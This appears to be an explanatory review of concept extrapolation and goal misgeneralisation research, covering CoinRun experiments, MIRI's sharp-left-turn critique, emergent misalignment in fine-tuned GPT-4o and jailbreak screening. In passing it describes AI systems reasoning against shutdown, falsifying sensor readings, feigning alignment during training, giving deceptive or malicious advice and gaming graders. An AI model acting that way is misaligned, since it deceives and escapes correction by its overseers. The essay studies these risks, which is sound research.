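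His main answer is that the reversed candidate should start with very little weight, partly because it is more complex. If describing the reversal takes ten extra bits, and each bit halves a candidate's weight, the reversed version has about a thousandth of the weight of the ordinary one and hardly affects the average. Armstrong said he didn't want to rely too much on complexity, and his account of wireheading suggests why. He ranks the wireheaded goal above the intended one in "probability, or simplicity, or fit", so a strong preference for simple goals could eliminate the reversed goal but favor the wireheaded one.

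He also argued that odd candidates cancel out. For every candidate in which a value disappears, there is another in which it doubles, and the average of 0 and 2 is 1, the original value. But a full reversal, to −1, has to be balanced by a candidate that triples the value. The cancellation works only if departures are symmetrical around the old value, which already assumes that the old value is the natural one to continue. When Filan pressed him on this, Armstrong compared it to the problem of induction, or why we should expect the future to resemble the past. Filan replied that people handle induction with a prior, and Armstrong then looked for one in complexity and in the pattern of other human values.

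That pattern is a better argument, since it would be surprising if just one human value inverted for no reason. Someone who wanted a low balance after a certain date would probably show some sign of it in what they said or did. People also have preferences about their preferences (meta-preferences), and most would say they don't want their values to reverse when a blockchain gets longer. Armstrong accepts that you can't derive values from behaviour alone, so this evidence depends on assumptions about how people's statements relate to their values. If you grant those assumptions, the blockchain itself isn't much of a problem.

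Filan's other, harder example was a change that turned off everyone's consciousness. This and a longer blockchain are both new features of the world, but only the loss of consciousness should change what an AI does. A rule such as "keep valuing the same things unless something relevant changes" works only if the AI can tell what is relevant, and Armstrong agreed that people use their own judgement for this. People can build that judgement into the system for changes they foresee. For changes they don't foresee, the AI has to extrapolate their sense of relevance too.

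### The contrast with corrigibility

If an AI might choose badly, its makers will want it to be corrigible, meaning that it lets them correct it. Armstrong told AXRP that corrigibility is itself a concept that needs extrapolating, from a well-intentioned human assistant to a superhuman one. But he sees corrigibility methods as quite different from concept extrapolation. They often involve replacing one utility function with another while trying to avoid the harm that such a swap typically causes. He includes his own earlier "indifference" methods in this group. In concept extrapolation, the AI uses the same process throughout to extend its values, and it treats a human's answer as evidence about what those values are.

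Concept extrapolation could avoid a conflict between old and new goals, because the AI never has to give up one goal for an unrelated one. But the AI's final goal then depends entirely on the extrapolation process. If both CoinRun candidates had been wrong, the human would have chosen the less bad one and the agent would have trained on it. A corrigible agent would still let its makers replace that goal later. Concept extrapolation could reduce how often people need to intervene, but they would still need to be able to.

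### Other remedies for game-playing agents

The simplest remedy for the CoinRun failure is to move the coin in some of the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in more levels made the failure less likely, and that 2% of levels was enough to prevent it. But designers can do this deliberately only if they have already noticed the ambiguity.

Other researchers have tried to find the revealing levels automatically. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents against an adversary that chooses the levels with the highest regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and what the agent earns there. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that the proxy goal fails in 0.5% of training levels. Ignoring the true goal then reduces the average reward by at most 0.005,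 so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may never correct it. An adversary would pick the levels where the proxy fails, because regret there could be close to 1. The researchers prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest achievable, its reward under any mix of the available levels is within the same margin of the best possible.

Their experiments used three maze games. With standard training, agents succeeded only when about 10% of levels separated the goals in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. In a game much like the earlier cheese mazes, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of levels separated the goals. When the most flexible adversary could calculate regret exactly, it succeeded in all three games, even with one such level in 100,000. When it had to estimate regret from experience, it did worse than standard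 training in the most complex game.

Regret-based training therefore helps when revealing cases are rare, but it assumes that the reward is correct in those cases. ACE had no reward in the new levels. The two approaches could be combined, so that an adversary searches for levels where the candidates disagree and a person judges them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future work treat the true goal as underspecified in such levels.

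An agent can also ask for help while it is acting. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a CoinRun agent with the coin on the right, then let it give control to an expert agent trained with the coin in random places. Asking for help when the agent was uncertain about its next action always worked better than never asking. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and asking at random times worked significantly better. Asking when a detector flagged an unusual observation worked only about as well as asking at random.

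To see what was possible, the researchers trained two further systems on the test levels to decide when to ask. The one given the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal features asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than with it absent (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state probably doesn't represent the coin. This matters for concept extrapolation because an agent can't be uncertain about a goal it can't represent. ACE worked from the game's images, which may be why it could find the coin.

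Later work on asking for help has been more encouraging in theory than in experiments. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods across 19 environments, with no access to the expert during training. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a near-optimal policy. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can learn to earn high reward even where some mistakes are permanent, while its total shortfall and its number of questions both grow more slowly than time. If the questions grew with the square root of time, for example, an agent would ask 100 in its first 10,000 steps but only 1,000 in its first million. The proof requires that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar situations and has a mentor who can help, but under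 those conditions asking could be more than a temporary measure.

An agent's old goal may persist even after a person chooses a good new one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, most of them on two different goals in succession. They then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 new combinations. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one the agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of Langosco and colleagues' result with the yellow gem and the red line. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have. The CoinRun agent trained for 200 million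 timesteps in which going right was always rewarded, then for 100,000 on the goal that a person chose for it, so some of its original preference for going right may well have survived.

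## Whether the method carries over to advanced AI

In July 2022 Armstrong and Gorman debated their approach with two critics from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. One of the critics, Nate Soares, published the exchange in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). Soares wrote imaginary dialogue for the other researchers whose plans he discussed, but here he used real quotations at Armstrong and Gorman's request, because he could not understand Armstrong's views from the published work.

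The other critic, Rob Bensinger, was responding to the company's founding plan. The company wanted today's AI systems to ask for guidance as standard practice when they face ambiguity, and it planned to improve that standard until it was good enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Bensinger expected little overlap between making an image classifier more cautious and making an AGI safe, and compared the two tasks to building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator. In his view, AGI is hard to align mostly because it brings new kinds of risk, so calling image classifiers "aligned" would give the field a false sense of progress. He agreed that somebody will have to solve value extrapolation eventually, but he thought the current bottleneck was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model.

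Gorman accepted that AGI alignment isn't just a larger version of making narrow systems robust. But she replied that nobody knows when or where superintelligence will arise, so developers need to put the foundations into every AI they build now, and researchers have to scale the problem down to something they can study. She also said the company was working towards the aims of interpretability in a better way. As an example, Armstrong said that when the algorithm gives a person a smiling face marked SAD to label, the picture shows which candidate rewards the algorithm is comparing.

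This clue is useful but limited. A head that responds to visible teeth and one that responds to the whole expression could both classify that picture differently from the head that responds to the written word, so the person still wouldn't know which feature the algorithm had found. They would also learn little about an AGI's plans from this clue.

### The sharp left turn

Soares's own objection depends on the sharp left turn, which he described in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that some AI will eventually master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without much specific training in them, just as humans reached the moon without first evolving to build rockets. He has in mind something like the difference between chimpanzees and humans, which wouldn't require the AI to redesign itself. He argues that the AI's abilities will then carry over to the new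 fields but its good behaviour won't.

His reason is that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Those lessons share a simple logical structure, just as many facts about counting apples follow from arithmetic, so a system that has learned some of them tends to pick up the rest. But this structure doesn't determine the system's goal, because good reasoning helps with almost any goal, and nothing equally strong steers the system towards the one people intended. Better reasoning can even undo earlier safeguards. For example, an AI that learned to accept shutdown in video games might later work out that shutdown would stop it from achieving whatever goal it has.

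Soares's central analogy is human evolution, which Langosco and colleagues also used. People are clever enough to understand that natural selection favoured leaving many descendants, but they use contraception anyway. This example is awkward for concept extrapolation because people can list the "intended" goal among the candidates and describe it exactly, yet they still don't adopt it.

Evolution is only one case, though, and it had no foresight. Soares acknowledges that human designers have a better chance because they can anticipate the problem and adjust how they train AI. Several researchers who commented on his post thought a sharp left turn unlikely, or wanted a more concrete account of how it would happen. A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to different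 assumptions about how much an AI acts on its own and how much people supervise it. Its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

The prediction is also hard to test in advance. Soares expects today's models to keep improving on measures of alignment, but he doesn't think this is much evidence about what happens later. He says he could change his mind if we gained a better technical understanding of intelligence, or if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't specify those levels.

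Armstrong replied that an AI's goals should change at the same time as its model of the world. In simple environments, simple proxies are good enough. As the AI develops a more complicated model, the proxies stop matching what people want, and the AI should then generate new candidates for its reward. In the HappyFaces benchmark, the labelled pictures stand for the simple environment and the unlabelled ones for the richer model. He told AXRP that a gain in capability can be thought of as a change, presumably an improvement, in the AI's world model, and that changing goals along with that model solves part of the alignment problem.

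But an AI's abilities can also grow without any change in its concepts. The AI that lowers carbon dioxide may have known from the start that sensor readings and gas levels could differ, and may later become skilled enough to falsify the readings. None of its concepts would have broken down, so a process triggered by new concepts might not start. In a reply to another researcher, Soares also expects many of an AI's gains in ability to come from outside its training, as people's abilities now come largely from culture and textbooks. If so, the extrapolation process would have to keep working inside the AI after its designers had stopped training it.

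Soares summed up Armstrong's message as "I want alignment to generalize when capabilities generalize", plus a hope of getting image classifiers to ask for labels on ambiguous data. He listed asking for labels among the "shallow alignment ideas that are worth implementing", and said it would be embarrassing not to try it. But he didn't think it explained how to make an AI pursue any chosen concept after a sharp left turn. He had been more hopeful about model splintering as a research subject. He concluded that concept extrapolation might slightly improve safety if other research solved the central problem. He judged at least nine of the other approaches more harshly, because he thought they either assumed the central problem away or tried to avoid it.

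Armstrong treats asking people as only a stopgap, so that part of the criticism does not apply to his main proposal. He also denies that he is trying to build up from image classification to AGI. He told AXRP that if he ever had a system to deploy on a powerful AGI, he would trust it because of a solid theory, developed with the help of toy experiments, and not because the method had worked on images. He compared this to the thought experiments that led to relativity. He had turned to experiments because, after many years, he felt that philosophy and mathematics alone had stopped producing the key insights, at least for the time being.

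The experiments have produced some theory, such as the proof that DivDis has the right target at only one mix rate. But that proof is about which features a set of predictors will learn, and doesn't show whether a capable agent will keep pursuing a goal. Thought experiments work in physics because the same laws apply to the imagined case and the real one. Soares and Bensinger doubt that the same laws apply to an image classifier and an AGI.

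### Describing a goal and instilling it

Thomas Larsen made a more technical objection in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas and Eli, 2022), an August 2022 survey of the field that he mostly wrote. He liked that concept extrapolation deals with unfamiliar data, which he considers one of the fundamental difficulties of alignment. But he couldn't see how to use it with deep learning, because a correct description of what people want doesn't give developers a way to make a network pursue it.

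Finding the right reward would remove the ambiguity from the designers' instructions, but it would not determine which goal the network learns. In reinforcement learning, the training program calculates the reward after the agent acts, and adjusts the network so that actions followed by higher rewards become more likely. The network does not need to represent the reward or what it measures. Suppose concept extrapolation has found the right reward, R*, and the agent behaves on every training level as an agent pursuing R* would. The agent may still be pursuing another goal that has led to the same behavior so far.

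Larsen thought the approach might work well with a model-based agent, which predicts the results of its actions and explicitly picks the action whose predicted results score highest under a given function. A traditional chess program works roughly like this. If you replace its scoring function with one that rewards losing pieces, it will try to lose pieces from the next move on. A network that has learned to choose moves directly has no such function to replace, so you would have to retrain it, and it might not learn what you intended.

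CoinRun provides some evidence that retraining can work, because the agent turned back for coins after training on the chosen reward. That agent is very unlikely to have understood that it was in training, but a more capable one might, and might then act as its trainers wished for its own reasons. Showing it more levels in which the candidate goals conflict wouldn't necessarily reveal this, since it could give the desired answer in all of them.

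Researchers often call specifying the right goal "outer alignment" and getting the system to adopt it "inner alignment", though Armstrong has said in a forum comment that people draw this line in different ways. When he announced the CoinRun results, he argued that misspecified and misgeneralised goals are the same problem, because in both cases the designer has failed to communicate what they meant. He thought inner alignment might be the one exception, but had come to feel that it wasn't independent either, since different solutions to outer alignment make it easier or harder. He left the argument for that last point to another post.

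Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun agent probably had no internal representation of the coin, which would make "get the coin" a hard goal to instil. A method that finds candidate goals among features the network already represents could plausibly identify goals that are easier to instil. This would help with Larsen's problem, but the agent could still learn some other goal that fits the same behaviour.

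### Whether capable AI would resolve the ambiguity unaided

A commenter on the CoinRun results made almost the opposite objection, that advanced AI may not need the method. To do science, an AI has to notice when its concepts stop working, come up with rival hypotheses and design experiments to test them. An AI that can do this should notice, on first seeing a coin away from the right-hand wall, that its past rewards fit two goals. It could then try each goal, or ask a human, and update its beliefs. An AI without these abilities would be too limited to improve itself, and therefore much less dangerous, unless it was superhumanly persuasive or controlled weapons.

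This is a good argument about what a capable AI will know. Listing rival explanations is an ordinary scientific skill, and an AI that has it may be able to produce better candidate goals than DivDis or ACE. But trying each goal in the new CoinRun levels would not have shown the agent which one was intended, because those levels contained no rewards. The agent would have needed a way to find out what its designers wanted and a reason to care about it.

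Suppose an agent can reach either the coin or the wall, but not both. It wants only to do what its designers intended, and it thinks each goal is equally likely to be the intended one. If success is worth 1, guessing earns 0.5 on average. If asking reduces the value of success by c, asking first earns 1 − c, so the agent should ask whenever c is below 0.5. An agent that simply wants to reach the wall earns 1 without asking and 1 − c if it asks, so it will never ask, even if it is certain that its designers wanted the coin.

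Both agents may be equally good at science. The first asks because its designers have already given it the goal of doing what they meant, and Soares and Larsen don't know how to guarantee that an AI has this goal. In another comment, Armstrong suggests that a trading AI built to maximise money could be perfectly safe if it noticed that money was originally a proxy for people satisfying their preferences. This suggestion has the same gap, because noticing the proxy would help only if the AI cared about the preferences.

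Greater capability probably makes the fourth premise, that the intended goal is listed, easier to satisfy, but not the sixth, that the system will pursue the result. It may also make the sixth harder to check. The commenter's argument works best for an AI that is already uncertain about its goal and wants to get it right, and concept extrapolation would be one way of trying to build such an AI.

### Evidence from language models

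Language models have since provided a clear example of training data that can be interpreted in several ways. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on the narrow task of writing insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. In later conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

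The lesson in this training data could be "write insecure code" or "harm the user". The researchers also trained control models, one on secure code and one on insecure code with an educational purpose, and neither became broadly misaligned. Changing the apparent reason for the code therefore changed what the model learned from it. Like moving the coin in a few training levels, this approach requires designers to know which unwanted reading to rule out.

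The CoinRun agent headed right fairly reliably, but the fine-tuned model, when asked the same question several times, sometimes gave an acceptable answer and sometimes a misaligned one. There may be no single goal that such a model has learned, so a method that picks one candidate goal and discards the rest would need some adapting.

In *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* (2025), Armstrong and Gorman repeated the fine-tuning, hoping to find a single "misalignment" feature that researchers could measure and reduce. They concluded instead that the fine-tuning had damaged the controls OpenAI had added, so the model was reverting to an older kind of text predictor that imitates people online. To test this, they asked the unmodified and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o to give an opinion of God as believers from several religions, and to act drunk.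 The unmodified GPT-4o then judged whether each answer seemed human. It rated the fine-tuned model's answers as much more human overall, but not those given as Jedi believers, which were included as a control.

Armstrong and Gorman had compared the insecure-code model only with the original GPT-4o. One of the original researchers objected that all their fine-tuned models had become less coherent, including those that stayed aligned, so the important question was whether the insecure-code model was more human-like than the control models. Armstrong and Gorman agreed that the suggested experiment was worth doing, and acknowledged that their hypothesis didn't explain why training on numbers with sinister associations had a similar effect.

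A few months later, OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) described a feature of the kind that Armstrong and Gorman had hoped for, a "misaligned persona" feature that controls the effect. Models learn many personas, or types of character, from their training text, and narrow training on wrong answers can bring out a bad one. Developers can monitor and adjust such a feature, which is closer to Bensinger's preferred approach than to asking people for labels. The finding also suggests that a pretrained model already contains some of the alternatives that a diversification method would have to search for.

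Betley and colleagues and OpenAI each observed a bad outcome and then looked for its cause, rather than starting with a list of candidate goals and choosing among them. The persona feature comes closest to a candidate, since it separates one reading of the data from others, but researchers found it by studying a failure they already knew about. The language-model experiments that do use explicit candidates, the ACE tests on tampered measurements and the reward model with 100 heads, produced predictors or scores, not agents pursuing a goal.

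Models may also learn to satisfy whatever grades them instead of doing what people want. Training rewards high scores, and a model can sometimes score higher by gaming the grading than by helping.

This is harder than ordinary underspecification because the wrong goal can fit the training data better than the right one. If a grader is wrong in 2% of cases, a model that always does what the grader rewards can get a perfect score, while a model that always does what people intended gets 98%. Diversification methods train every candidate to fit the labelled data, so they could exclude the intended goal unless they allowed for some wrong labels. The ACE experiments on measurement tampering avoided this problem by using reliably labelled examples. To use the same approach on a large model, designers would need tasks whose grades they could trust, and those would probably be the easier ones.

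### Aligned AI since 2023

When the CoinRun result came out, Gorman told Fortune that ACE was much better than existing systems at avoiding false connections. The article gave the example of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, and attributed the crash to training data that showed people crossing only at crosswalks. Gavin Leech's 2023 index of AI safety research was more restrained. It estimated that four people were working on concept extrapolation and described the CoinRun result as having "solved a toy problem".

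Much of the company's other work has addressed faults in existing language models. According to a company announcement in Silicon Canals' *Aligned AI's breakthrough enables AI systems to "think" in human-like concepts*, it won a CogX prize in September 2023 for two tools, one that measures gender bias in language models and one that constrains them to produce unbiased text. In 2022 it had released an open-source program that screens prompts for attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The company's later paper on that problem, *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), describes a screening method that stopped nearly all of a set of attacks that repeat a harmful request with random changes to its spelling and punctuation.

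These products fit the founding plan of selling safety tools for current AI and improving them over time. They do little to address Bensinger's doubt that such tools would lead to methods for AGI, because a system can screen prompts very well without any account of the underlying model's goals.

Armstrong has continued to work on how models generalise. The 2025 Shallow Review, another index of the field, lists him and Oliver Daniels among researchers who try to guide a model's weights during pretraining. The two published the full description of ACE that year. ACE's measurement-tampering experiments come closer than CoinRun did to the problem of models that game their graders. But the model's task was to detect tampering by someone else, so the experiments don't show whether a model could learn not to tamper with measurements itself.
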